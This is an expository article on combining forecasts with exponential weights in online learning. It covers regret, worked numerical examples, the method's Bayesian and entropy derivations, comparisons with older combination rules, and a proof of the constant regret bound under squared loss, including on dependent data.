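# Combining forecasts with exponential weights: regret guarantees and what happens to them on dependent data

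## The forecasting problem and how regret is measured

Prediction with expert advice is the study of how to combine forecasts from several sources into one when nobody knows in advance which source will be accurate. It belongs to online learning, the part of machine learning theory in which a method must predict each observation before seeing it. The standard method, exponential weights, forecasts a weighted average of the sources' forecasts, and each source's weight shrinks exponentially with its past error. Under squared error, the total error of this average exceeds that of the best single source by at most a constant times the logarithm of the number of sources, for any data within known limits.

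In this theory, an expert is any source of forecasts, skilled or not. It may be a fixed formula, a statistical model or a person. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, allow it to be a black box with unknown computing power and private information. Haussler, Kivinen and Warmuth (1998), in *Sequential Prediction of Individual Sequences Under General Loss Functions*, let one expert's forecast depend on what the others forecast in the same round.

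### The protocol

There are N experts and T rounds. Round t runs as follows:

1. Each expert i announces a forecast f(i,t), a number between 0 and 1.
2. The forecaster sees all N forecasts and announces a single number p(t) in the same interval.
3. The outcome y(t), also between 0 and 1, appears.
4. The forecaster incurs the squared loss (p(t) − y(t))², and each expert i incurs (f(i,t) − y(t))².

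The forecaster thus learns how every expert did, including those it gave little weight. The interval from 0 to 1 is only a choice of units. If temperatures and their forecasts all lie between −10 and 30 degrees, the width B of the interval is 40. Adding 10 and dividing by 40 rescales them to lie between 0 and 1, and losses in the original units are 40² = 1,600 times larger.

The total loss of an expert, or of the forecaster, is the sum of its squared losses over the T rounds. Regret is the difference between two such totals:

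Regret(T) = (forecaster's total loss) − (smallest total loss of any single expert over the same rounds).

In the table below, two experts forecast the chance of rain on four days, and the outcome is 1 if rain falls and 0 if not. The forecaster averages the two forecasts, which is simpler than using exponential weights but enough to show how regret is calculated.

| Round | Expert A | Expert B | Forecaster | Outcome | Loss of A | Loss of B | Forecaster's loss | Regret so far |
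|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Total | | | | | 0.50 | 1.14 | 0.66 | |

Expert A finishes with the smaller total, so the regret after four rounds is 0.66 − 0.50 = 0.16. After round 2 the regret was negative, at 0.32 − 0.40 = −0.08. Each expert had by then missed once by 0.2 and once by 0.6, for a total loss of 0.40, while the midpoint had missed twice by 0.4, for a total of 0.32. Squared loss penalizes one large miss more than two moderate ones, so an average of forecasts can have a smaller total loss than every expert it combines. With outcomes of 0 or 1 and the absolute difference as the loss, exponential weights never beat the best expert, but under squared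 loss they sometimes do. Proving both claims is an exercise in Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi.

Regret compares the forecaster with a single expert followed every day. Following B on day 2 and A on the other days would have given a total loss of only 0.18, but regret does not use this harder standard.

### Why the comparison is with the best expert in hindsight

No method can guarantee a small total loss on every sequence, though that would be a more obvious goal. If each outcome is whichever of 0 and 1 lies farther from the forecast, the forecaster misses by at least one half every time and loses at least 1/4 per round, or 250 over a thousand rounds. Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1997), in *How to Use Expert Advice*, note that for the absolute difference, too, nothing beats random guessing in the worst case, so analysing total loss alone is fruitless.

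A forecaster who always announces 0.5 loses exactly 250 over a thousand rounds of zeros and ones, and no method can guarantee a smaller loss. It is still a poor method. If it rains every day and one expert always announces 1, that expert loses nothing and the forecaster has a regret of 250. Regret distinguishes this failure from unavoidable loss. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues explain why small regret is a reasonable goal. Most sequences look random to the forecaster, but if there are not too many experts, they look random to the experts too, so no expert gets far ahead of the forecaster. The difficult sequences have a pattern that one expert exploits, and the forecaster has to notice quickly which expert is doing well.

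Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, reaches the same definition from ordinary statistics. If the outcomes are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), each is drawn independently from the same distribution. When that distribution has variance σ², the best constant forecast is its mean, with expected total loss σ²T. A forecaster who does not know the distribution can fairly be judged by the excess of their expected total loss over σ²T, the smallest that any fixed number can achieve. The same comparison can be made without a distribution by using actual losses instead of expected ones. Regret is then the forecaster's total loss minus the smallest total loss that any fixed number achieves on the sequence that actually occurred.

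Small regret on every sequence is then possible, and Orabona proves it for a simple game in which every constant between 0 and 1 is an expert. The forecaster predicts the average of all past outcomes. After T rounds, its total loss exceeds that of the best constant by at most 4 + 4 ln T, even if an adversary picks each outcome after seeing the forecast. The proof uses the fact that one new observation changes an average of t numbers by at most order 1/t, and these changes add up to order ln T. The bound is about 32 after a thousand rounds, or 0.03 per round, and about 59 after a million, or 0.00006 per round.

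A bound of this kind is called an individual-sequence guarantee because it holds for every possible sequence of outcomes, without assuming a probability model. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi allow any mechanism to produce the outcomes, including one that is deterministic, random, or adversarial and responsive to the forecaster's behaviour.

Such general guarantees do not ensure accurate forecasts, because regret measures only performance relative to the experts. If both experts forecast 0 every day and it rains every day, each loses 1 per round. A forecaster who averages them also loses 1 per round, so its regret is zero. Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, distinguish two kinds of result. Relative results bound the combined method's mistakes in terms of the mistakes of the pool's members. Absolute results need a further assumption about the data and a pool chosen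 to do well under it. A user who wants accurate forecasts must find at least one good expert by other means.

### Data that are not i.i.d.

In classical theory, as Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi describe it, the statistician treats the outcomes as one realisation of a stationary random process (one whose probabilistic behaviour does not change over time), estimates the properties of that process from past outcomes, and ranks prediction rules by their expected loss. The simplest version assumes the outcomes are i.i.d., but real series often violate this assumption. Three artificial streams violate it in different ways.

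In an *autoregressive series*, each value depends on the one before. Take

y(t) = 0.5 + 0.8 × (y(t−1) − 0.5) + e(t),

where e(t) is a fresh random shock, uniform between −0.1 and 0.1. A series that starts between 0 and 1 stays there. After a value of 0.9 the next is 0.82 on average, not 0.5, so the observations are clearly not independent. The influence fades, though. The correlation between values ten rounds apart is 0.8¹⁰, about 0.11, and at twenty rounds it is about 0.01.

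A *series with a sudden break* can consist of independent draws without being i.i.d. Suppose the values scatter around 0.3 for the first 500 rounds and around 0.7 after that. No constant forecast does better than 0.3 before the break, but after it an expert that always forecasts 0.3 loses 0.16 more per round than one that always forecasts 0.7.

The third stream is a *random walk*, in which each value is the previous value plus a shock. This is the autoregressive equation with 0.8 replaced by 1. Shocks accumulate instead of dying out, and the series has no level to which it tends to return. With shocks of the size above, the standard deviation of the displacement after 100 rounds is about 0.58, more than half the width of the unit interval, so the walk can soon leave limits fixed at the start.

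Mixing is the usual term for dependence that fades. In a mixing process, any event that concerns the series up to today is almost independent of any event that concerns it from k rounds ahead onwards, once k is large, and this holds for all such pairs of events at once. A mixing coefficient measures the dependence that remains. One common version is the largest gap, over all pairs, between the probability that both events happen and the product of their separate probabilities. It is zero for i.i.d. data at every k of 1 or more, and it falls geometrically for the autoregressive series above. It does not fade for the random walk, because today's level is part of every later level.

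The draws in the series with a break are independent, so its mixing coefficients are all zero, but the first 500 rounds are a bad guide to the next 500. Fading dependence and an unchanging distribution are separate assumptions, and inferring future accuracy from past accuracy generally requires some form of both. Regret is defined without either assumption. The 0.16 in the table depends only on the forecasts and outcomes, so it would be the same whichever kind of stream had produced those four days.

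### Where the idea came from

Regret is an older idea than online learning. Orabona traces it to the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1951 proposed measuring a decision by how far it falls short of the best action for the true state of the world. Savage called this quantity "loss" and disliked the word "regret", which he found "charged with emotion". The name apparently came from John Milnor in the same year. James Hannan extended the idea to repeated games in 1957 and found a randomised strategy whose average regret tends to zero as the game is repeated.

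The version with experts dates from around 1990. Littlestone and Warmuth, whose paper first circulated in 1989 and reached a journal in 1994, studied yes-or-no predictions. Their master algorithm takes a weighted vote over a pool of N algorithms and, when the vote is wrong, multiplies the weight of each algorithm that erred by a fixed factor β below 1. If some algorithm in the pool makes at most m mistakes, the master algorithm makes at most a constant times (log N + m). Vovk (1990), in *Aggregating strategies*, generalised both this scheme and Bayesian updating to a much wider range of losses. When a constant multiplies m, the gap to the best expert can still grow in proportion to that expert's mistakes. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues therefore studied the gap itself and found that, for the absolute loss, its worst case grows like the square root of T ln N. Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A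 decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, removed the forecasts from the problem. Their method requires only a bounded loss for each option in each round. In their example, a gambler splits a fixed stake among friends before each race and wants to end the season nearly as well off as if the luckiest friend had placed every bet.

Economists had been combining forecasts for two decades by then, with other aims. In *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969, reprinted 2001), Bates and Granger combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, with weights based on past errors, and found that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either set. They argued against discarding the worse forecast, since it nearly always contains some independent information. In *Combining forecasts* (1989), Clemen notes that many regard their paper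 as the field's founding article, and his bibliography lists more than 200 items.

The survey *Forecasting* (2020) recounts that the early methods in this tradition chose weights to minimise the variance of past errors or fitted them by least-squares regression. Suppose two unbiased forecasts have uncorrelated errors with variances 1 and 2. Weights of 2/3 and 1/3 then give a combined error variance of 2/3, which is lower than either. Finding the best combination is a more ambitious target than matching the best single expert, but it relies on assumptions about the errors. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of this work, notes that a combination is unbiased or optimal only under some assumptions about the forecasts. Regret bounds need weaker assumptions, but they guarantee only that the forecaster never falls far behind the best expert, not that it finds the best mixture.

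The rule also has many names because it has several origins. Freund and Schapire called it Hedge. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi call it the exponentially weighted average forecaster. Orabona prefers the weighted average algorithm, the name Kivinen and Warmuth gave it in 1999, and lists a further rediscovery under another name. Vovk's *Competitive On-line Linear Regression* refers to a family of "multiplicative weight" or "exponential weight" algorithms. Some of the variation is in notation. Multiplying a weight by β raised to the power of the loss is the same as multiplying it by exp(−η × loss), where η is the learning rate and β = exp(−η).

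The methods differ in two substantive ways. In its original form, Hedge incurs the weighted average of the experts' losses, whereas a forecaster who announces the weighted average of the experts' forecasts incurs the loss of that single forecast. With equal weights in the rain table, Hedge's total loss is 0.82 and the forecaster's is 0.66. Vovk's aggregating algorithm also uses exponential weights, but it may announce a forecast other than the weighted average.

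## How the weighting rule works

Exponential weights need only one record per expert, its total squared loss so far.

### The algorithm

Let L(i,t) be the total squared loss of expert i over the first t rounds, with L(i,0) = 0. The forecaster fixes a learning rate η above zero before the first round. Round t then has three steps:

1. The forecaster gives each expert i the weight w(i,t) = exp(−η × L(i,t−1)) / Σⱼ exp(−η × L(j,t−1)), where the sum runs over all N experts.
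2. The forecaster announces p(t) = Σᵢ w(i,t) × f(i,t).
3. The outcome y(t) appears, and the forecaster adds (f(i,t) − y(t))² to the total of each expert i.

All N experts start with a total loss of zero, so each begins with weight 1/N. Dividing by the sum of the exponentials makes the weights add up to 1, which keeps the combined forecast between the lowest and highest expert forecasts.

The forecaster can get the same weights without storing totals, by multiplying each weight after every round:

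w(i,t+1) = w(i,t) × exp(−η × (f(i,t) − y(t))²) / Σⱼ w(j,t) × exp(−η × (f(j,t) − y(t))²).

The two forms agree because the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi misprints this update with the previous round's forecasts in the denominator.

The agreement also depends on η staying constant. Van der Hoeven (2021), in *The many faces of online learning*, calls the form with totals "lazy" and the step-by-step form "greedy", and shows that they generally differ once η changes. Suppose two experts' total losses differ by 2 when η drops from 1/2 to 1/4. Before the drop, the better expert has e¹ ≈ 2.72 times the weight of the other. The lazy form applies the new η to all past losses, so the ratio falls at once to about 1.65. The greedy form keeps the ratio at 2.72 and applies the new η only to later losses.

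The formula in step 1 is a softmax, a function familiar from neural networks that exponentiates each number in a list and divides each result by the sum of the results. Here the numbers are the negative total losses multiplied by η. *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers* (2026) writes expert weights as a softmax. Koehler (2026), in *The Learning from Experts Problem*, uses "softmax" for a different function, (1/η) × ln Σⱼ exp(−η × L(j,t)), which is a smooth version of the maximum of the negative losses. Its negative is a smooth version of the smallest total loss, and the derivative of that negative with respect to L(i,t) is the weight of expert i.

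The weights depend only on the differences between the experts' total losses, because subtracting the same number from every total multiplies all the exponentials by the same factor, which cancels. This helps avoid rounding problems on long streams. At η = 1/2, ordinary double precision rounds exp(−η × L) to zero once a total passes about 1,490, and subtracting the smallest total first prevents this. Subtracting the forecaster's own total loss instead makes each weight proportional to exp(η × regret against that expert). Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi call the cancellation the beauty of the method. Their polynomial weights are powers of the regret against each expert, with zero for any expert that has done worse than the forecaster, so they depend on the forecaster's own past forecasts as well as on the experts' losses.

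### A worked example

In every round, expert A forecasts 0.2, B forecasts 0.5 and C forecasts 0.8. The learning rate is 1/2, and the outcomes of the four rounds are 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.1. In round 1 the weights are equal, so the combined forecast is 0.5.

| Round | Forecast | Outcome | Loss of A | Loss of B | Loss of C | Forecaster's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.1600 |
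| 2 | 0.524 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.0311 |
| 3 | 0.535 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.0704 |
| 4 | 0.551 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.2034 |
| Total | | | 1.11 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.4649 |

The weights behind these forecasts come from the running totals. In each cell the numbers belong to A, B and C in that order.

| After round | Total losses | exp(−total/2) | Sum | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
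| 1 | 0.49, 0.16, 0.01 | 0.783, 0.923, 0.995 | 2.701 | 0.290, 0.342, 0.368 |
| 2 | 0.74, 0.20, 0.02 | 0.691, 0.905, 0.990 | 2.586 | 0.267, 0.350, 0.383 |
| 3 | 1.10, 0.29, 0.02 | 0.577, 0.865, 0.990 | 2.432 | 0.237, 0.356, 0.407 |
| 4 | 1.11, 0.45, 0.51 | 0.574, 0.799, 0.775 | 2.148 | 0.267, 0.372, 0.361 |

For example, the forecast in round 2 is 0.290 × 0.2 + 0.342 × 0.5 + 0.368 × 0.8, or 0.524 with unrounded weights. C leads for three rounds but misses by 0.7 in the last, which puts B narrowly ahead. B's weight rises in that round even though B misses by 0.4, because C does much worse. The forecaster's final regret is 0.4649 − 0.45, or about 0.015.

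The weights change slowly. A has lost more than twice as much as B and still holds 27% of the weight. The largest possible loss in one round is 1, which multiplies an expert's weight by exp(−1/2) = 0.61 before the division. If one expert loses 0.01 more per round than another, its weight takes 139 rounds to fall to half of the other's and 921 rounds to fall to a hundredth.

*Online Aggregation of Probability Forecasts with Confidence* (2021) notes that a larger learning rate makes the weights adapt faster. But for data between 0 and 1, the standard proof of the constant regret bound covers the weighted average only for rates up to 1/2. For other intervals, this limit is inversely proportional to the square of the interval's width, so for temperatures in an interval 40 degrees wide it is 1/3,200.

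### Weights as probabilities

Koehler derives the rule from Bayes' theorem. Suppose one of the experts is right, in the sense that each outcome is drawn from a Gaussian distribution centred on that expert's forecast, with variance σ². The forecaster does not know which expert is right and gives each a prior probability of 1/N.

If expert i is right, the probability density of the outcome y(t) is a constant times exp(−(y(t) − f(i,t))² / (2σ²)). Multiplying the densities over t rounds adds up the squared errors in the exponent, so by Bayes' theorem the posterior probability of expert i is proportional to exp(−L(i,t) / (2σ²)). This is the exponential weight with η = 1/(2σ²), where σ² is the model's variance. The weighted average is the posterior mean, which minimizes expected squared loss if the model is true.

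The link with Bayes' theorem is even more direct when experts announce probabilities and each expert's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Then exp(−loss) is that probability, so exponential weighting with η = 1 is exactly Bayesian updating. *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers* proves this identity, and *Efficient Logistic Regression with Mixture of Sigmoids* (2026) uses it to predict yes-or-no outcomes. Squared loss also fits this scheme because, as van der Hoeven notes, it matches the logarithmic loss of Gaussian distributions.

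At η = 1/2 the Gaussian has variance 1, so its standard deviation is as large as the whole interval of possible outcomes. Under this model, a miss of 0.7 is still 0.79 times as likely as a miss of 0.1, so one bad round is only weak evidence against an expert and the weights change slowly. The model is plainly false, because a Gaussian centred on 0.5 puts 62% of its probability outside the interval that contains every outcome. Real errors may also depend on one another, and perhaps no expert is right.

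The regret bound still holds because it is an individual-sequence guarantee. Its proof relates the weights, forecasts and losses through inequalities that hold for any outcomes in the interval, without averaging over possible outcomes. The Gaussian model suggests a formula, but the proof does not use the model. Koehler likewise notes that the method works very well on arbitrary data despite its Bayesian derivation.

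Only someone who accepts the Gaussian model can read B's weight of 0.37 after the four rounds above as the probability that B is right. Accepting the model would also change the learning rate. If the experts' errors are typically about 0.1, the natural choice of variance is 0.01 and the matching η is 50, a hundred times the largest rate for which the proof holds.

### Weights as a compromise

A second derivation uses no probability model. The forecaster wants weights that favour experts with small past losses, but does not want to rely too heavily on a few of them. One measure of this concentration is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, between the weights and equal weights:

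D(w) = Σᵢ wᵢ × ln(N × wᵢ).

It is 0 for equal weights and reaches its maximum, ln N, when one expert has all the weight. Exponential weights are the weights that minimise

Σᵢ wᵢ × Lᵢ + D(w)/η,

where Lᵢ is the total past loss of expert i. The first term is the expected past loss of an expert drawn at random with these weights, and the second is the entropy penalty.

The proof takes a few lines. Let vᵢ = exp(−η × Lᵢ)/Z be the exponential weights, where Z is the sum of the exponentials. Taking logarithms gives Lᵢ = −(ln vᵢ + ln Z)/η. With this substituted for Lᵢ, the quantity to minimise becomes

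(1/η) × Σᵢ wᵢ × ln(wᵢ/vᵢ) − (1/η) × ln(Z/N).

The second term does not depend on w. The sum in the first term is the relative entropy between w and v, which is never negative and is zero only when w = v. The exponential weights are therefore the only minimiser.

After the four rounds of the example, three choices of weights compare as follows.

| Weights on A, B, C | Expected past loss | Entropy penalty | Total |
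|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.690 | 0 | 0.690 |
| 0.267, 0.372, 0.361 | 0.648 | 0.021 | 0.669 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.450 | 2.197 | 2.647 |

Putting all the weight on B would lower the past loss by about 0.2 compared with the exponential weights, but it would raise the penalty by almost 2.2. A larger η reduces the penalty for concentrating the weight. *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), which applies the same formula to a different problem, describes how the distribution gathers where the loss is low as η grows and stays close to its starting point as η shrinks.

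The multiplicative update solves a similar problem one round at a time. Van der Hoeven obtains it by replacing the total past loss with the latest loss, and the equal weights in the penalty with the current weights. Each update is a compromise between reducing the latest loss and staying close to the current weights.

The result is older than the theory of experts. *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference* (2025) traces the finite case to an exercise in Kullback's 1959 textbook and the general formula to Donsker and Varadhan in 1976. Zellner rediscovered it in statistics in 1988. It also appears in PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the error of randomised predictors on new data. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) explains that exponential weights are the distribution that minimises one of the theory's standard bounds.

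### Neighbouring rules

*From Many Models, One* (Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Li, 2026) compares exponential weights with several older ways of combining forecasts. Some of these rules give quite different weights for round 5 when applied to the losses in the worked example.

| Rule | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Next forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average (η = 0) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
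| Exponential weights, η = 1/2 | 0.267 | 0.372 | 0.361 | 0.528 |
| Exponential weights, η = 10 | 0.001 | 0.645 | 0.354 | 0.606 |
| Follow the leader | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Inverse mean squared error | 0.177 | 0.437 | 0.386 | 0.563 |

At η = 0 every exponential equals 1, so the weights never change. The combined forecast is then the simple average, which does not use past losses but is often hard to beat in practice.

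As η grows without limit, the weight of every expert behind the leader tends to zero, and the rule becomes follow the leader, which copies the expert with the smallest total loss so far. If several experts tie for the lead, Ballarin and colleagues divide the weight equally among them. In the example, the rule copies C in rounds 2, 3 and 4 and switches to B for round 5. A difference of 0.06 between two totals is enough to move all the weight, and this sensitivity makes the rule perform badly on some sequences. *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) describes exponential weights as follow the leader with an entropy term added, which is the same as the minimisation problem above.

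Weights inversely proportional to mean squared error (MSE) resemble exponential weights but behave differently over time. *Forecast combinations* credits them to Bates and Granger, who measured the errors over a recent window and ignored correlations between experts. Stock and Watson later raised the MSE to a power k before inverting it, so k = 0 gives the simple average. Since 1/MSEᵏ = exp(−k × ln MSE), these weights are also a softmax, but of the logarithm of the error. They therefore depend on the ratios of the experts' errors, whereas exponential weights depend on the differences between total losses.

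Suppose the four outcomes of the example repeat until 100 rounds have passed. The mean squared errors are the same as after four rounds, so the inverse weights are still 0.177, 0.437 and 0.386. The differences between the total squared errors are 25 times larger, so the exponential weights at η = 1/2 are now about 0.0002, 0.68 and 0.32. If the outcomes keep repeating, B ends up with nearly all the exponential weight.

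Which behaviour is better depends on whether the aim is to match the best combination or the best single expert. For the two unbiased forecasts described earlier, with uncorrelated errors of constant variance 1 and 2, inverse weights settle near the best combination, which has error variance 2/3. Exponential weights with any fixed positive η eventually put almost all the weight on the more accurate forecast, so their error variance approaches 1. The inverse-weight formula divides by zero when an expert has made no errors, so Ballarin and colleagues add a small constant to each mean squared error.

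Statisticians use another related rule to combine fitted models. *Forecast combinations* describes Akaike weights, which are proportional to exp(−AIC/2). The AIC is an information criterion that rewards a close fit to the data and penalises extra parameters. Akaike weights have the same exponential form, but the usual AIC measures fit to the data used to estimate the model, whereas exponential weights depend on the accuracy of forecasts that the experts made before the outcome was known.

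According to *Exp-Concavity of Proper Composite Losses* (2018), the aggregating algorithm can merge forecasts by taking their weighted average when the learning rate suits the loss, as 1/2 does for squared loss on data between 0 and 1. Other ways of merging allow a larger rate and a slightly smaller regret bound.

### Picking one expert at random

A forecaster can also use the weights as probabilities, draw one expert in each round and copy its forecast. This suits problems in which an average makes no sense, such as choosing between two roads. The expected loss of the draw is

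Σᵢ w(i,t) × (f(i,t) − y(t))²,

the weighted average of the experts' losses, or mean loss. It is the loss that Freund and Schapire's Hedge incurs.

The actual loss depends on chance. If losses lie between 0 and 1, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the actual total over T rounds exceeds the total mean loss by at most √((T/2) ln(1/δ)). For a thousand rounds and δ = 0.05, this is about 39. Announcing the weighted average avoids this randomness, and its loss never exceeds the mean loss.

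This follows from Jensen's inequality. For a convex function, one whose graph curves upwards, the value at a weighted average of points is at most the weighted average of the values at those points. Squared loss is a convex function of the forecast. Applied to the experts' forecasts in round t, the inequality gives

(p(t) − y(t))² ≤ Σᵢ w(i,t) × (f(i,t) − y(t))².

For squared loss the size of the difference is also easy to find. Write each expert's error as (f(i,t) − p(t)) + (p(t) − y(t)) and square it. In the weighted sum the cross terms cancel, because the weighted average of f(i,t) − p(t) is zero. Hence

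mean loss − loss of the average = Σᵢ w(i,t) × (f(i,t) − p(t))².

The right-hand side is the weighted variance of the experts' forecasts. It does not involve the outcome, so the forecaster knows the saving before the outcome appears. The saving is zero only if all experts with positive weight agree.

In round 1 of the example, the three experts have equal weights and forecast 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the outcome is 0.9. The experts' mean squared loss is (0.49 + 0.16 + 0.01)/3 = 0.22, while the squared loss of their average forecast, 0.5, is 0.16. The difference of 0.06 is the variance of the three forecasts. With absolute loss, averaging the forecasts would give no improvement in this round. The experts miss by 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, which averages 0.4, and the forecast of 0.5 also misses by 0.4. The two are equal because absolute loss, although convex, is linear over forecasts on the same side of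 the outcome.

Over all four rounds, the mean loss totals 0.696 and the loss of the weighted average forecast totals 0.465. B's loss totals 0.45, so drawing an expert at random has an expected regret of 0.246 and averaging has a regret of 0.015.

Any upper bound on the total mean loss therefore applies to the loss of the average forecast as well. Ballarin and colleagues prove their regret bounds for the mean loss and use Jensen's inequality to extend them to the average forecast. A bound for the average forecast does not necessarily apply to the mean loss. Suppose one expert always says 0, another always says 1, and every outcome is 0 or 1, so that each expert's squared loss is always 0 or 1. The regret of the weighted average forecast can then be kept below a constant on every sequence, but no way of choosing the weights does this for the mean loss.

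## Why regret under squared loss stays below a constant

Averaging the experts' forecasts gives a smaller loss than the mean loss, and under squared loss the saving is large enough to keep regret below a constant. Suppose every forecast and outcome lies between 0 and 1, and the forecaster uses exponential weights with a fixed learning rate η of at most 1/2. Then, for every sequence of outcomes and every T,

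forecaster's total loss ≤ (smallest total loss of any single expert) + (ln N)/η.

At η = 1/2 the last term is 2 ln N, or about 4.6 for ten experts. This term does not depend on T, so the regret per round is at most about 0.0046 after a thousand rounds and 0.0000046 after a million. The proof, which follows Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, uses only a second derivative and Jensen's inequality.

### Exp-concavity

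Fix an outcome y and consider the function

F(z) = exp(−η(z − y)²)

of the forecast z. A loss is exp-concave for a given η if exp(−η × loss) is a concave function of the forecast, one whose graph curves downwards, whatever the outcome. For squared loss, differentiating twice gives

F′(z) = −2η(z − y) × F(z),

F″(z) = 2η × (2η(z − y)² − 1) × F(z).

F(z) is always positive, so F″(z) is zero or negative exactly when (z − y)² ≤ 1/(2η). For data between 0 and 1 the squared error never exceeds 1, so every η up to 1/2 satisfies the condition. A larger η violates it when the forecast is 0 and the outcome is 1.

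F is the bell curve from the Bayesian derivation, with standard deviation 1/√(2η). A bell curve is concave within one standard deviation of its centre and convex further out. At η = 1/2 the standard deviation is 1, so the whole unit interval lies in the concave part wherever the outcome falls. At η = 2 the standard deviation is 1/2, so forecasts that miss by more than 1/2 lie in the convex tails.

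### The proof

*One round.* For a concave function, Jensen's inequality runs in the opposite direction from the convex case. Applied to F and the experts' forecasts in round t, it gives

exp(−η(p(t) − y(t))²) ≥ Σᵢ w(i,t) × exp(−η(f(i,t) − y(t))²).

*All rounds.* Let W(t) = Σᵢ exp(−η × L(i,t)), so that W(0) = N. The weight w(i,t) equals exp(−η × L(i,t−1))/W(t−1). Multiplying it by exp(−η × the latest loss) brings the total in the exponent up to date, so the right-hand side of the inequality is simply W(t)/W(t−1). Now multiply the inequalities for rounds 1 to T. On the left, the losses add up in the exponent. On the right, each W(t) cancels against the next denominator, which leaves

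exp(−η × forecaster's total loss) ≥ W(T)/N.

*The best expert.* W(T) is a sum of N positive terms, so it is at least as large as the term that belongs to the best expert. If L* is that expert's total loss, then

exp(−η × forecaster's total loss) ≥ exp(−η × L*)/N.

Taking logarithms and dividing by −η gives the theorem.

The four rounds of the earlier example, with three experts and η = 1/2, show how much room each step leaves.

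| Round t | W(t−1) | W(t) | W(t)/W(t−1) | exp(−forecaster's loss/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 2.701 | 0.900 | 0.923 |
| 2 | 2.701 | 2.586 | 0.957 | 0.985 |
| 3 | 2.586 | 2.432 | 0.941 | 0.965 |
| 4 | 2.432 | 2.148 | 0.883 | 0.903 |
| Product | | | 0.716 | 0.793 |

The last column exceeds the one before it in every round, as it must. The product 0.716 limits the forecaster's total loss to −2 ln 0.716 = 0.669, and the actual total is 0.465. Keeping only expert B's term raises the limit to 0.45 + 2 ln 3 = 2.647. The increase is large because the three experts still have similar weights. When one expert's total loss is far below the others', its term makes up nearly all of W(T), so dropping the other terms changes the limit little.

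### Where the saving comes from

Taking the logarithm of the one-round inequality gives an upper limit on the forecaster's loss:

(p(t) − y(t))² ≤ −(1/η) × ln Σᵢ w(i,t) × exp(−η × loss of expert i).

The right-hand side is the exponential mixture of the experts' losses. When the losses are close together, it is lower than the mean loss by roughly η/2 times their weighted variance. A forecaster who incurs the mean loss therefore exceeds the right-hand side in every round where the experts' losses differ, and the sum of these excesses can grow without bound.

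The loss of the average forecast is also below the mean loss, by exactly the weighted variance of the forecasts. When errors are at most 1, changing a forecast changes its squared loss by at most twice as much, so the variance of the losses is at most four times the variance of the forecasts. The gap between the mean loss and the mixture is therefore at most about 2η times the variance of the forecasts. Averaging lowers the loss by at least this much when η is at most 1/2, the same limit that the second derivative gave. In round 1 of the example, the mean loss is 0.220, the mixture is 0.210 and the loss of the average forecast is 0.160.

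### What the proof assumes

The argument uses four premises:

1. *The errors stay within the range for which the forecaster set η.* At η = 1/2, no expert may miss by more than 1.
2. *The forecaster learns each outcome before computing the next weights.* Otherwise the weights lack the latest losses, and the sum in the one-round inequality no longer equals W(t)/W(t−1).
3. *The comparison is with one fixed expert over all T rounds.* The last step keeps a single term of W(T), and that term contains one expert's losses from beginning to end.
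4. *The learning rate is small enough and does not change.* The cancellation needs the same η in every factor.

The bound does not require the outcomes to be independent. The one-round inequality holds for every value of y(t), so y(t) may depend on earlier outcomes, on the experts' forecasts or even on p(t) itself. With ten experts, the bound is 4.6 on both the autoregressive series and the series with a sudden break. The forecaster also does not need to know T in advance, because neither the weights nor the inequalities depend on it.

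The first premise restricts the experts' errors, not the position of the data. The concave part of the bell curve moves with the outcome, so the premise still holds when a random walk leaves the unit interval, as long as every expert's forecast stays within 1 of the outcome.

The third premise can also be replaced with a more demanding comparison, but this raises the regret bound. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi treat every fixed weighted average of the N experts as an expert and apply exponential weights to this infinite collection. For losses between 0 and 1, the regret against the best such average is then at most (N/η) × ln(eηT/N). With three original experts, η = 1/2 and a thousand rounds, this bound is about 37, compared with 2.2 for the regret against the best single expert. The bound also grows with the logarithm of T.

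### Data on other scales

Suppose forecasts and outcomes lie in an interval of width B. Dividing the data by B divides every squared loss by B², and the weights stay the same if η grows by the factor B². The condition η ≤ 1/2 on the rescaled data therefore becomes

η ≤ 1/(2B²),

and the regret in the original units is at most

2B² × ln N.

The constant can be large. For ten experts and temperatures in an interval 40 degrees wide, the bound is 3,200 × ln 10, or about 7,370 squared degrees. Spread over a year of daily forecasts, that is about 20 squared degrees a day, the same squared loss as an error of about 4.5 degrees every day. The guarantee becomes informative only over decades.

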